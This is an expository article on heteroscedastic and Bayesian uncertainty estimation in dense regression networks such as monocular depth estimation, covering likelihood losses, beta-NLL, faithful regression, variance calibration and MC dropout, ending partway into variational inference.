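# Heteroscedastic and Bayesian uncertainty in dense regression networks, and its use to flag unreliable outputs

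## What dense regression is and what can make its outputs unreliable

Dense regression networks predict a continuous value, such as a distance, a brightness or an X-ray attenuation, for every pixel of a photograph or scan. Robots, cars and medical scanners can use the resulting maps, but a wrong number in a map looks just like a right one. Researchers have therefore built networks that attach an uncertainty estimate to each number. In heteroscedastic regression, the network predicts the variance of its own error at every pixel. Bayesian methods measure how much the prediction varies across different networks that all fit the training data. Both approaches produce an uncertainty map, which a system can use to warn that some or all of an output may be wrong.

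### The task and its data

The usual test case is monocular depth estimation, which recovers distance from a single image. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image*, define the output as a depth map D, where D(u, v) is the distance from the camera to the first surface along the ray through pixel (u, v). Metric depth estimation gives this distance in metres, while relative depth estimation gives depths only up to an unknown scale. The problem has no unique answer, because a doll's house close to the lens and a real house across the street can produce the same picture. A network therefore relies on regularities learned from many examples, such as perspective, shading, which objects hide which, and the usual size of a chair, and its depth map is unreliable where those regularities don't hold.

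Image denoising and computed tomography (CT) are also dense regression tasks. Macdonald, März and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Neural Networks as Instability Detectors for Image Reconstructions*, describe both as recovering an unknown image x from measurements y = Ax + η, where A represents the measuring process and η is noise. In denoising, A leaves the image unchanged, so the network only has to remove the noise. In CT, A turns a slice of the body into X-ray projections. A conventional formula converts the projections back into a rough image, which a network then cleans up. If the scanner has covered too few angles, the network must also fill in edges that the projections did not record. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Fails to Localize Error*, cite earlier findings that reconstruction methods can lose small structures or add ones that the patient does not have.

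Training requires images with known answers, which for depth come from sensors. Four collections recur in research on uncertainty. Silberman, Kohli and colleagues recorded *NYU Depth Dataset V2* with a Microsoft Kinect, and it contains 1,449 labelled pairs of colour and depth images from 464 indoor scenes. KITTI contains driving scenes from in and around Karlsruhe, Germany, with distances measured by a laser scanner on a car roof. Make3D is an older and much smaller set of 534 outdoor photographs, also with laser-scanned depths. ApolloScape also contains driving scenes, and experimenters have used it as a source of out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which are images of a kind not represented in the training data.

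### Why an ordinary network gives no sign of doubt

Most dense regression networks consist of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder is a stack of layers that turns the image into coarser and coarser grids of features, so that each cell summarizes a larger part of the scene. This lets the network relate a chair leg to the floor and the far wall. The decoder enlarges the coarse grid step by step until it has one value per pixel, usually mixing in finer features from the encoder's earlier layers to recover detail. Designs differ mainly in the encoder. Early ones used convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels, while recent ones use vision transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models* (Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich, 2025) uses Depth Anything V2 for its experiments, a model that joins a transformer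 encoder called DINOv2 to a decoder built for dense prediction.

Training adjusts the network's weights to bring its output close to the measured values. A common loss is the mean squared error,

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - y_i^*)^2,$$

where $y_i$ is the predicted depth at pixel i, $y_i^*$ is the measured depth and n is the number of pixels with a measurement. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, observe that a network with this loss learns the mean of the plausible answers and that the usual regressor outputs a single number, with no room for a set of answers.

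Suppose a pixel lies on the outline of a chair 2 m away, with a wall 5 m away behind it. The training set contains many patches that look almost the same, and the sensor recorded 2 m for half of them and 5 m for the other half. The output with the smallest average squared error is 3.5 m, where there is no surface. This is one reason why depth maps tend to be blurred at edges. Elsewhere in the picture, the network may also output 3.5 m for the front of a cabinet that really is 3.5 m away. A user cannot tell from the depth map that one of these outputs is an average of two incompatible answers. A plain regressor produces nothing comparable to the score an image classifier gives each class, though even those scores can mislead.

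### The probability behind the uncertainty estimates

The remedy is to predict a probability distribution. Its mean is the average value, 3.5 m in the case of the chair's outline. Its variance is the average squared distance from the mean, here 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 square metres, and the square root of the variance, 1.5 m, is the standard deviation. Most work on dense regression assumes a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, which its mean μ and variance σ² determine completely:

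$$p(y \mid \mu,\sigma^2) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma^2}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

About 68% of a Gaussian lies within one standard deviation of the mean and about 95% within two. A Gaussian fits poorly at the chair's outline, where the true distribution has two peaks and the Gaussian's single peak falls in the empty space between them. A standard deviation of 1.5 m would still be a useful warning.

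Likelihood is the probability (for continuous values, the probability density) that a model assigns to the observed data. If a network predicts 3 m with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, a measurement of 3.1 m has a likelihood about 160,000 times that of a measurement of 3.5 m. The standard way to train a network to output both a mean and a variance is to minimize the negative logarithm of the likelihood, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

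The same idea extends from outputs to the network itself. A prior is a probability distribution over the network's weights W before training, and it is usually broad. After the data $\mathcal{D}$ come in, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the distribution over weights in the light of what the data show:

$$p(W \mid \mathcal{D}) \;\propto\; p(W)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, W).$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input and $y_i$ its measured answer. Weights that make the measured answers improbable lose probability, and the posterior concentrates on those that remain plausible. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for a modern network, so practitioners approximate it. One method is Monte Carlo (MC) dropout, which runs the network several times with random units switched off.

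### Data uncertainty and model uncertainty

*What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017) made the terms aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty standard in computer vision. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, while epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance about which model is right. More data of the same kind should shrink epistemic uncertainty but leave aleatoric uncertainty unchanged.

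A single room can produce both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty at a chair's outline is aleatoric, because in another thousand photographs of chairs, some outline pixels would still fall on the chair and some on the wall. Uncertainty at a mirror is also aleatoric. Silberman's team note that the Kinect returns missing or spurious depths at shiny surfaces, so a larger Kinect dataset would contain more mirrors but also more bad measurements of them. If the room also contains a harp, and no training image did, the uncertainty about the harp is epistemic, because many different settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but give different predictions for the harp. A few hundred labelled photographs of harps would remove most of this uncertainty. Kendall and Gal's depth maps show the same pattern. Their aleatoric estimates were high at occlusion boundaries, on reflective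 surfaces and at large distances, and their epistemic estimates rose for things that were rare in training, including people in one indoor scene.

Aleatoric noise can be homoscedastic, with the same variance for every input, or heteroscedastic, with a variance that depends on the input. The homoscedastic assumption is wrong for the room. Floorboards that run toward a vanishing point allow a precise estimate, while the estimate at the chair's outline may be off by more than a metre. A single variance would overstate the error on the floor and understate it at the outline, and it could not be used to flag some pixels as less reliable than others.

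The division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the available information and the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which counts as chance until someone learns the coin's full physical state. After that, any remaining uncertainty is epistemic. *JUCAL* (2026) points out that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty. In depth estimation, for example, no number of single photographs can distinguish a doll's house from a house, but one tape-measure reading would. Liu and colleagues propose correcting a depth map's scale with a few such reference points. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that a richer model can sometimes explain what a simpler one has to treat as irreducible.

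A stronger objection is that the two categories do not cover everything. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that some uncertainty is not aleatoric, yet no amount of data from the deployment distribution can reduce it, although a single observation of another type would eliminate it. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) adds that researchers use each term for several distinct quantities. For example, the average noise that a model predicts is only an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and can be very inaccurate. The terms are still useful if the input, the class of models and the source of further data stay fixed. But a "data uncertainty" map shows a network's estimate of the noise, which may differ a good deal from the actual noise.

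### Three ways for an output to be unreliable

The simplest case is an error on a familiar kind of input, as when a network trained on NYU Depth V2 gets some pixels wrong in another ordinary room. Liu and colleagues list where depth errors persist even in current models: object boundaries, thin structures such as wires, transparent and reflective surfaces, and the sky, which has no finite depth to predict.

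An OOD input is an image that is wholly or partly of a kind the training data do not represent. Early depth networks trained on NYU Depth V2 failed on KITTI, and vice versa, because the scale of the scenes and the cameras differed. Foundation models train on millions of varied images, so far fewer kinds of image are unfamiliar to them, though medical, satellite and underwater images often still are. In reconstruction, the unfamiliar part can be small. Macdonald and colleagues inserted the silhouette of a dove into CT slices, and in their denoising test they replaced the usual Gaussian noise in half of each image with scattered black and white pixels. The dove stands in for pathological changes, which are rare in training data and are also what a doctor is looking for. However, a network may generalize well to a new kind of scene, and a warning that correctly marks the scene as new would then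 be a false alarm about the error.

An adversarial input is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network's output wrong. The attacker typically uses the network's own gradients to search for a small change that moves the output toward a chosen target. For denoising, Macdonald and colleagues search for a change that minimizes both its own size and the distance between the network's output and a corrupted target image. Similar attacks work on depth networks. Wong and Cicek (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, found imperceptible changes that made the network predict every vehicle in a street scene as 10% closer, or erased one vehicle from the predicted scene and left the rest in place. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation*, changed a car's predicted distance from 20 m to 80 m.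 Networks with better encoders are still vulnerable. In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (2025), an attack that changed no pixel value by more than 8 steps out of 255 raised the typical errors of two depth models with DINOv2 encoders on NYU Depth V2 from 0.49 and 0.46 to much larger values.

An uncertainty signal that catches one of these problems can miss another. At the chair's outline, every network that fits the training data well will output about 3.5 m. Because these predictions agree, a measure of disagreement such as the spread under MC dropout stays low, although the nearest surface is 1.5 m from the predicted depth. A predicted variance of 2.25 square metres would correctly flag the pixel as unreliable. The predicted variance may fail on the harp, however, because the network learned to output variances from its errors on training images, none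 of which showed a harp. The value it gives there is an extrapolation and may well be low.

Kendall and Gal trained a network on Make3D and tested it on Make3D's outdoor images and on the indoor images of NYU Depth V2. Its average predicted variance was 0.485 on Make3D and 0.461 on NYU Depth V2, while the variance from MC dropout rose from 2.78 to 4.87. They concluded that epistemic uncertainty increases on unfamiliar data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* rejects this as a general claim. The objection seems right, because the result comes from one network and one pair of datasets, and ordinary training does not determine how either variance behaves far from the training data.

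Adversarial images are harder to reason about because they are almost identical to familiar ones and contain no new object that would make the networks' predictions differ. In the denoising experiment of Macdonald and colleagues, the damage from the attack had a correlation of 0.81 with changes in the predicted variance, but only 0.20 with changes in the MC dropout variance. Both methods scored 0.44 on images with unfamiliar noise. The scores for the two kinds of input are not comparable, because one test compared the uncertainty with changes in the output and the other with the altered region of the input. The attack targeted only the reconstruction. An attacker who knew how the system computes its uncertainty could add a third term to the search to keep the uncertainty low.

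## Training a network to predict its own error variance

A dense regression network needs only one extra output channel to predict a variance at every pixel. Training that channel is harder because depth datasets don't include target variances. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend (1994) trained networks of a few dozen units without such targets, and the core of their method has hardly changed since. They added a second output unit to a network that already predicted a mean, used an exponential function to keep the new output positive, and trained both outputs to maximize the likelihood of the data.

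### A loss that needs no uncertainty labels

Take one pixel with measured depth y, predicted mean μ and predicted variance σ². The residual r = y − μ is the error of the prediction. The negative logarithm of the Gaussian density is then

$$-\log p(y \mid \mu,\sigma^2) = \frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2 + \frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

The last term is a constant and has no effect on training. Averaging the rest over the n pixels that have a measurement gives the Gaussian NLL for an image:

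$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{r_i^2}{2\sigma_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log\sigma_i^2\right).$$

A larger predicted variance shrinks the squared-residual term of the loss but raises the log-variance term, so the network can't lower its loss just by predicting a large variance at every pixel. If the variance were fixed at the same value for all pixels, minimizing the loss would be equivalent to minimizing the mean squared error.

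The derivative of the per-pixel loss with respect to σ² is (σ² − r²)/(2σ⁴), which is zero when σ² = r². On a new image r is unavailable, so the network has to predict the same σ² for all pixels it cannot tell apart. Over such a group, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the average of r². At the chair's outline, this gives the variance of 2.25 square metres from the earlier example. The squared residual thus acts as the label for the variance output, which Nix and Weigend call an "invented" target, and the only supervision comes from the depth measurements.

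Most networks output the log variance s = log σ², as Kendall and Gal recommend, and the per-pixel loss becomes ½e^(−s)r² + ½s. The exponential turns any number into a positive variance, and the loss avoids dividing by a variance that may be close to zero. Some designs instead use softplus, a smooth function that is always positive, and add a small constant so that the variance cannot fall below it.

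Suppose the residual r at a pixel is 0.5 m. For three predicted standard deviations σ, the table shows the loss and the size of its gradient with respect to the predicted mean, r/σ².

| Predicted σ | r²/(2σ²) | ½ log σ² | Loss | Gradient on the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 12.5 | −2.30 | 10.20 | 50 |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 | −0.69 | −0.19 | 2 |
| 2 m | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.125 |

The loss is lowest where the predicted standard deviation σ equals the size of the residual. It penalizes underestimating σ more than overestimating it by the same factor. A σ five times too small raises the loss by 10.4 above its minimum, while one five times too large raises it by only 1.1.

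Nix and Weigend tested the method on artificial data whose noise level they had set. After training on 1,000 points, they drew 100,000 new ones and found 67.0% within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, against 68.3% and 95.4% for an exact Gaussian. The predicted standard deviation had a correlation of 0.548 with the size of the actual errors, compared with 0.584 for the true standard deviation. Even the true standard deviation predicts individual errors only roughly, because a noisy measurement can land close to the mean by chance.

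### How the variance changes what the network learns

The last column of the table shows how strongly one pixel influences the predicted mean during training. The same half-metre error has 400 times more influence at σ = 0.1 m than at σ = 2 m. Kendall and Gal call this effect learned loss attenuation. At a mirror, where the Kinect often records a spurious depth, a large predicted variance keeps the bad label from distorting the rest of the network. Nix and Weigend had described the same benefit earlier, calling it weighted regression. In their artificial test, training the mean and variance jointly lowered the normalized squared error on new data from 0.593 to 0.570, and a perfect model would have scored 0.563. Most of the gain came where the noise was low, and accuracy fell slightly where it was high.

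The predicted variance tracks the network's errors whatever their cause, which can harm training. Once σ² is close to r², the gradient r/σ² is close to 1/r, so its magnitude is about 20 for a pixel with an error of 5 cm and 0.5 for a pixel with an error of 2 m. Under squared error, the magnitudes would be 0.05 and 2. The NLL therefore gives the pixel with the smaller error more influence, whereas squared error gives it less. This helps if the 2 m error comes from a faulty label, but does harm if it comes from a thin chair leg that the network hasn't yet learned to detect.

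### The Laplace version and faulty depth labels

Large errors are so improbable under a Gaussian that a few faulty labels can dominate the training. At σ = 0.5 m, a label that is 5 m off adds 50 to the loss and pulls on the mean ten times as hard as a label that is 0.5 m off. The Laplace distribution has heavier tails, meaning that it gives more probability to values far from the centre. Its density and the resulting loss, again without the constant, are

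$$p(y\mid\mu,b) = \frac{1}{2b}\exp\!\left(-\frac{|r|}{b}\right), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{Laplace}} = \frac{|r|}{b} + \log b.$$

With a Laplace likelihood, the network predicts a scale b instead of a standard deviation, and the variance is 2b². The b that minimizes the loss is the average absolute residual. The loss gradient with respect to the predicted mean has size 1/b whatever the residual, so at b = 0.5 m, a label that is 5 m off produces the same size of gradient as one that is 5 cm off.

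The Laplace scale b is also less sensitive to outliers than the Gaussian standard deviation σ. If 99 of 100 similar pixels have an error of 0.1 m and one has an error of 5 m because of a faulty label, that pixel raises the best-fitting σ from 0.1 m to 0.51 m, but the best-fitting b only from 0.1 m to 0.15 m.

Kendall and Gal used the Laplace form in their experiments because they typically found that absolute errors worked better than squared ones for vision regression. Both forms are still in use. A driving network in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026) uses a Gaussian loss for depth and a Laplace loss for some of the numbers that describe detected objects. *Efficient Hybrid CNN-GNN Architecture for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) adds a Laplace-type term, |r|/e^s + s, to an ordinary absolute-error loss. It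 labels s the log variance, but the term is smallest when e^s equals |r|, so e^s is a distance in metres, not a variance in square metres. Anyone who builds error bars from such an output has to check whether the loss trained it as a distance or a variance.

Nair, Hochgeschwender and Olivares-Mendez (2022), in *Maximum Likelihood Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether the heavier tails help when depth labels contain sensor faults. They added simulated Kinect noise to cleaned labels from NYU Depth V2. They then trained a U-Net, a convolutional encoder-decoder, on about 27,000 pairs of images and depth maps with a Gaussian, Laplace or evidential loss. Evidential regression trains one network to output the parameters of a distribution over means and variances. The researchers trained each version three times and evaluated it on separate images with clean labels.

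They measured accuracy by the root mean squared error (RMSE) and evaluated the uncertainty with an interval score, which is the width of the network's 95% interval plus a penalty for each true depth that falls outside it. The penalty is proportional to the distance between the true depth and the interval. A lower score is better, and unlike the NLL, the score can be compared between Gaussian and Laplace outputs.

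The Gaussian, evidential and Laplace networks all did worse when trained on faulty labels than on clean ones. The Gaussian network's interval score worsened most. The evidential network's score changed little, but its depth errors grew considerably. The Laplace network changed least on both measures. It was also the best calibrated overall, meaning its stated uncertainty most closely matched the observed uncertainty. The Gaussian network was overconfident where its confidence was high, and the evidential network's calibration varied widely between runs.

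These results support the Laplace loss for data with faulty labels, though not as a better choice everywhere. On nine standard regression datasets to which Nair's group added no outliers, it did about as well as the other losses. A one-dimensional test showed where the difference arises. When 10% of the labels were outliers, the Gaussian network's predictions broke down, and so did those of an ensemble of Gaussian networks, so averaging did not repair the loss. (The group also tried its depth networks on unfamiliar and adversarial images.)

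### When a high variance holds back the mean

Nix and Weigend warned in 1994 that training the mean and variance together can fail early on. The network predicts low variance for examples it happens to fit first, which gives them more weight, and high variance for those it has not yet fitted, which gives them less weight, so it may never learn them.

Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, showed how severe this can be. They trained a small network on 1,000 points from a sine wave of amplitude 0.4 with almost no noise (standard deviation 0.01). With squared error, the network learned the wave within 100,000 updates. With the Gaussian NLL, it still missed much of the wave after 10 million. None of the several optimizers they tried brought the RMSE below 0.1, ten times the noise level.

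The network first fits a nearly straight line through the wave. Errors above and below the line balance, so nothing pushes it to bend, and the variance output settles near the average squared error, about 0.08 for a flat line. When the network starts to fit one stretch of the wave, the variance there falls toward the true noise level of 0.0001. Each point in that stretch then has 800 times the weight of a point elsewhere. An error of 0.01 in the fitted stretch produces a gradient of magnitude 100, while an error of 0.4 at an unfitted crest produces one of magnitude 5, so further training mostly refines the stretch that already fits well. Seitzer and colleagues calculated that the gradients match those of squared-error training on a dataset where the unfitted points are almost never sampled. The chance of drawing such a point falls from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

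The correct wave would still give the lowest NLL. The problem is the path gradient descent takes toward it, so a different loss that is minimized by the same wave can help.

The same thing can happen to a single isolated example. In *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022) generated 500 points, nearly all between 2.5 and 7.5 on the horizontal axis, with one isolated point at 0.5 and another at 9.5. The NLL-trained network quickly fitted the densely sampled region, raised its predicted variance at 9.5 to account for the large error there, and never fitted that point. The same network trained with squared error fitted both isolated points. An NLL-trained network could similarly fail to fit a harp that appears in only one training photograph. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) describes this mechanism in datasets where some target values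 are rare, and calls it optimization laziness.

A network trained with negative log-likelihood (NLL) may neglect the examples that matter most. For a robotics task, Seitzer's group trained networks to predict how an object moves when an agent slides it. The NLL-trained network assigned high uncertainty to part of the data and fitted it poorly. The group found that this part contained the physical interactions the network most needed to get right.

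### Remedies that change the gradients

Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each example's loss by a power of its own predicted variance:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\beta} = \lfloor\sigma^{2\beta}\rfloor\left(\frac{r^2}{2\sigma^2}+\frac{1}{2}\log\sigma^2\right).$$

The brackets mark the factor as a constant during training, so the network can't lower the loss by changing it. The gradient on the mean becomes r/σ^(2−2β). With β = 0 this is the ordinary NLL gradient. With β = 1 the variance cancels, and the gradient on the mean is the same as under squared error. The group recommends β = 0.5, which weights examples by 1/σ. In the earlier example with a residual of 0.5 m, the gradients of 50, 2 and 0.125 become 5, 1 and 0.25.

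With β = 0.5 the network learned the sine wave without difficulty. In the sliding task, the test RMSE fell from 0.0192 to 0.0064, slightly below the 0.0068 from training with squared error. On a small standard dataset on building energy use, it fell from 2.25 to 1.12, but squared error still did better at 0.92.

The results for depth are less impressive. Seitzer's group removed the transformer module from the AdaBins depth network and trained the rest on NYU Depth V2. The RMSE was 0.3854 m with the NLL, 0.3789 m with β = 0.5 and 0.3776 m with squared error. The ordinary NLL therefore raised the RMSE by only about 2% over squared error, and setting β = 0.5 removed most of that increase. But it also lowered the log-likelihood on test images, where higher is better, from −4.52 to −7.50. The group presents depth as following the same trends as its other tasks, which is fair for the RMSE but not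 for the likelihood. It did find the depth maps noticeably sharper. For a system meant to flag bad pixels, a slightly better mean may not justify a worse predicted distribution. The result might still be acceptable if the variances rank the pixels in the right order, which the log-likelihood does not show.

Even with β = 1, the variance output's gradients still affect the mean, because the two outputs usually share most of the network's layers. Stirn and colleagues prevent this by stopping those gradients before they reach the shared layers. They also multiply the gradient on the mean by σ², which turns it into the squared-error gradient. The mean then gets exactly the same training updates as it would in a network with no variance output. The researchers call such a network faithful and prove that it is as accurate as one that predicts only the mean.

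The experiments used 11 standard tabular datasets and an image task that resembles dense regression. In the image task, an autoencoder compresses a picture of a handwritten digit into a few numbers and predicts a mean and a variance for every pixel of the original.

| Training method | Lowest or tied RMSE (of 11 datasets) | RMSE, naval propulsion dataset | RMSE, digit images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, mean only | baseline | 0.0247 | 0.759 |
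| Gaussian NLL | 1 | 0.533 | 2.27 |
| β-NLL, β = 0.5 | 7 | 0.159 | 0.850 |
| β-NLL, β = 1 | 6 | 0.0262 | 0.780 |
| Faithful | 11 | 0.0247 | 0.759 |

Stirn and colleagues compared calibration only among methods whose means were not significantly less accurate than those of the mean-only network. Of these methods, the faithful networks had the best or joint best calibration on 8 of the 11 tabular datasets, although on several datasets a method with a less accurate mean had a lower calibration error. Stirn and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also prevents a faithful network from being more accurate than its mean-only counterpart, so the network cannot benefit from loss attenuation. On one of their other datasets, which measures how well a CRISPR system suppresses genes by destroying their RNA, β-NLL was more accurate than the mean-only network, with an RMSE of 0.272 against 0.279.

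Recent dense networks often separate the training signal for the prediction from the one for its uncertainty. *UA-Depth* (2026), which repairs depth maps for robots that handle objects of any material, trains its depth output only with a separate depth loss. It then trains the uncertainty map to match the errors in that output, including errors in the depth gradient, so that misplaced edges also count. The network in *The frame-level leakage trap* (2026), which splits a photograph into surface colour and lighting, first learns an accurate mean and then switches to the heteroscedastic loss, much as Nix and Weigend advised.

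Other remedies change the distribution or its parameterization rather than the gradients. *CAAL* (2026) lists heavy-tailed likelihoods such as Student's t, and a Gaussian expressed in its natural parameters, μ/σ² and a multiple of −1/σ². *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025) compared this natural version with the usual one. The usual heteroscedastic loss did better than squared error in that test, so the training failure is evidently not universal. The natural version could lose accuracy when the data contained no noise.

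In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) report that training with the negative log-likelihood (NLL) generally did not make the predicted mean less accurate. They trained modern networks on molecules, tabular data and photographs of faces until the mean converged. In estimating people's ages from photographs, every loss gave an average error between 4.86 and 4.90 years. They suspect that earlier researchers used the NLL on validation data to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and so stopped before the mean had converged.

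This explanation fits some of the results. Seitzer's group selected networks by validation likelihood in the robotics task, where the NLL did badly, and by accuracy in the depth task, where the NLL did almost as well as squared error. But the explanation cannot account for the sine wave, where the network failed over 10 million updates. The failure seems to be real but to depend on the data and the network, and there is little evidence that it does much harm to depth estimation.

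### Variances that come out too small

Jordahn and colleagues found a different problem in their experiments. A large network can fit its training labels almost exactly, including their noise. Its residuals on those examples then approach zero, and so does the variance that minimizes the loss. As a result, the network also predicts tiny variances for new inputs, where its errors are much larger.

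β-NLL and Stirn's faithful method change the gradients, but this does not cure overconfidence because they still fit the variance to errors on examples that also trained the mean. *Cross-Fitting for Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026) tested both approaches on networks that infer a simulation's hidden parameters from its output. β-NLL with β = 1 and a loss adapted from Stirn's both stayed overconfident, and β-NLL closed less than a tenth of the log-likelihood gap to the cross-fitted method. The cross-fitted method also became overconfident when its variance was fitted to residuals from the mean's own training examples.

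If the mean overfits, its training errors seriously understate the variance. Training the variance on held-out data avoids this. Nix and Weigend split their examples in half, trained the mean on one half, froze it, and trained the variance on its squared errors in the other half. They then trained both outputs together on a new split.

A simpler correction is to train both outputs together and then multiply every variance by one constant, chosen on held-out data. Jordahn and colleagues found that this worked well because the predicted variances were often in the right order and wrong only in scale. Without the rescaling, the likelihoods on new data were extremely poor.

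They also propose a method that trains the variance predictor after the mean. It freezes a network trained to predict only the mean, then uses held-out data to fit a linear variance predictor to each layer's features. The final distribution is an average over these predictors. On the face photographs, the method reached an NLL of 3.25 (lower is better), against 3.32 for β-NLL, 3.37 for the ordinary NLL and 3.60 for the faithful method, all after rescaling. On one molecular task, it beat the jointly trained networks with as few as 200 held-out examples. β-NLL did better on a housing dataset, with 0.434 against 0.519.

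The faithful method may score poorly because the layers before its variance output learn only from errors in the mean. If one feature of the input determines the mean and another determines the noise, this training does nothing to preserve the second feature, so it may never reach the variance output. Jordahn and colleagues avoid this by using the earlier layers, and Nix and Weigend gave their variance unit its own hidden layer with direct access to the input. Shielding the mean from the variance may therefore weaken the variance estimate, which a warning system relies on. Neither Jordahn's group nor the cross-fitting experiments used depth images, so the size of this effect in a dense network is unknown.

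### What the variance output measures

The usual name for the variance output is aleatoric uncertainty, but the loss compares it with the squared residual, and the residual contains more than noise. For a given input x and a predicted mean μ(x), the expected squared residual splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\mu(x))^2 \mid x\big] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]-\mu(x)\big)^2}_{\text{misfit of the model}}.$$

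The negative log-likelihood (NLL) doesn't distinguish noise in the data from error caused by the model's poor fit. If the network is too small or has trained too briefly to fit some part of the data, the predicted variance includes the resulting error as though it were noise. A larger network could remove that error, so much of the uncertainty shown in a data-uncertainty map may come from the model.

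Nix and Weigend demonstrated this on recordings of a laser's intensity. The only known noise was a rounding error of at most half a unit in the measuring equipment. The predicted standard deviations ranged from 0.50, the minimum they had imposed, to 6.92. Nearly all of the excess over the minimum came from errors in the network's fit, and they used it to map where their model was poor.

Stirn and colleagues found the same on clean digit images, which had no noise to predict. Most of the methods they tested gave high variances along the edges of the strokes, where the autoencoder had lost detail in compression. They then added artificial noise to the images, trained a second network on the noisy versions and subtracted the first network's variance from the second's. The difference recovered the pattern of the added noise. This subtraction needs clean and noisy versions of the same data, which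 an ordinary depth dataset does not provide.

On real depth images, it is hard to tell from a variance map whether a network has learned the noise correctly. *HybridFlow* (2025) reports that the variance maps of heteroscedastic networks on NYU Depth V2 closely resemble their depth maps, and suggests that the networks may have failed to learn the noise at different distances. The resemblance could also occur in a network that had learned the noise correctly, because depth errors tend to grow with distance and its variance map would therefore look somewhat like its depth map.

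For flagging errors, the mixture is partly an advantage, because a user who wants to know whether a depth is wrong does not much care whether the sensor or the network is at fault. However, the variance output can only include kinds of misfit that occurred during training or in the held-out data that set its scale. Even on new measurements from the same laser, 88.0% of errors fell within two predicted standard deviations, down from 94.9% on the training data.

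Farther from the training data, the loss does not constrain the variance. It is a sum over training pixels, so two networks that agree on every training image have the same loss, even if one predicts a standard deviation of 0.1 m for the harp and the other 3 m. Jordahn and colleagues point out that a classifier whose output changes smoothly has to pass through 50% between one class and another, so it is uncertain at least near the boundary, whereas a Gaussian regressor has separate outputs for the mean and the variance, and both can change smoothly without the variance ever rising. If the network outputs the log-variance s, unfamiliar features shift s up or down, which multiplies or divides the variance by the exponential of the shift's size. The direction of the shift depends on weights that were fitted to other images.

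## Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference

For inputs like the harp, where a variance output can only extrapolate, Bayesian methods use the posterior over the weights W. If it were known, the prediction for a new image x* would be an average over every possible setting of the weights:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, W)\, p(W \mid \mathcal{D})\, dW.$$

Bayesian inference averages the predictions from all settings of the network's parameters, weighting each by its posterior probability. The resulting predictive distribution is wider where plausible networks disagree more. MC dropout approximates this average with little computation.

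### Why the exact posterior is out of reach

Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to a constant. Turning it into a proper distribution requires the average likelihood of the training data over all settings of the weights,

$$p(\mathcal{D}) = \int p(W)\prod_i p(y_i \mid x_i, W)\, dW,$$

and this integral has no known formula for a neural network. Brute force doesn't help either. The small version of Depth Anything V2 has 24.8 million weights, so a grid with only ten values per weight would have 10 to the power of 24.8 million points.

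Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples weights from the posterior without computing its normalizing constant. In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) use it as their reference for the exact answer, but their networks have 50 hidden units. The method is far too slow for a depth network.

Variational inference settles for an approximation. It picks a family of simple distributions q(W) and searches for the member closest to the posterior. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(W) − log p(W | 𝒟) over weights drawn from q, which is zero only if the two distributions are the same. The divergence still contains the unknown posterior, but it can be rearranged:

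$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(W\mid\mathcal{D})\big) = \log p(\mathcal{D}) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_q\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid W)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(W)\big).$$

The constant log p(𝒟) does not depend on q, so we can ignore it when searching for the best q. Of the other two terms, one favours weights that fit the data and the other keeps q close to the prior. Together they form a loss that we can minimize by gradient descent instead of computing the intractable integral.

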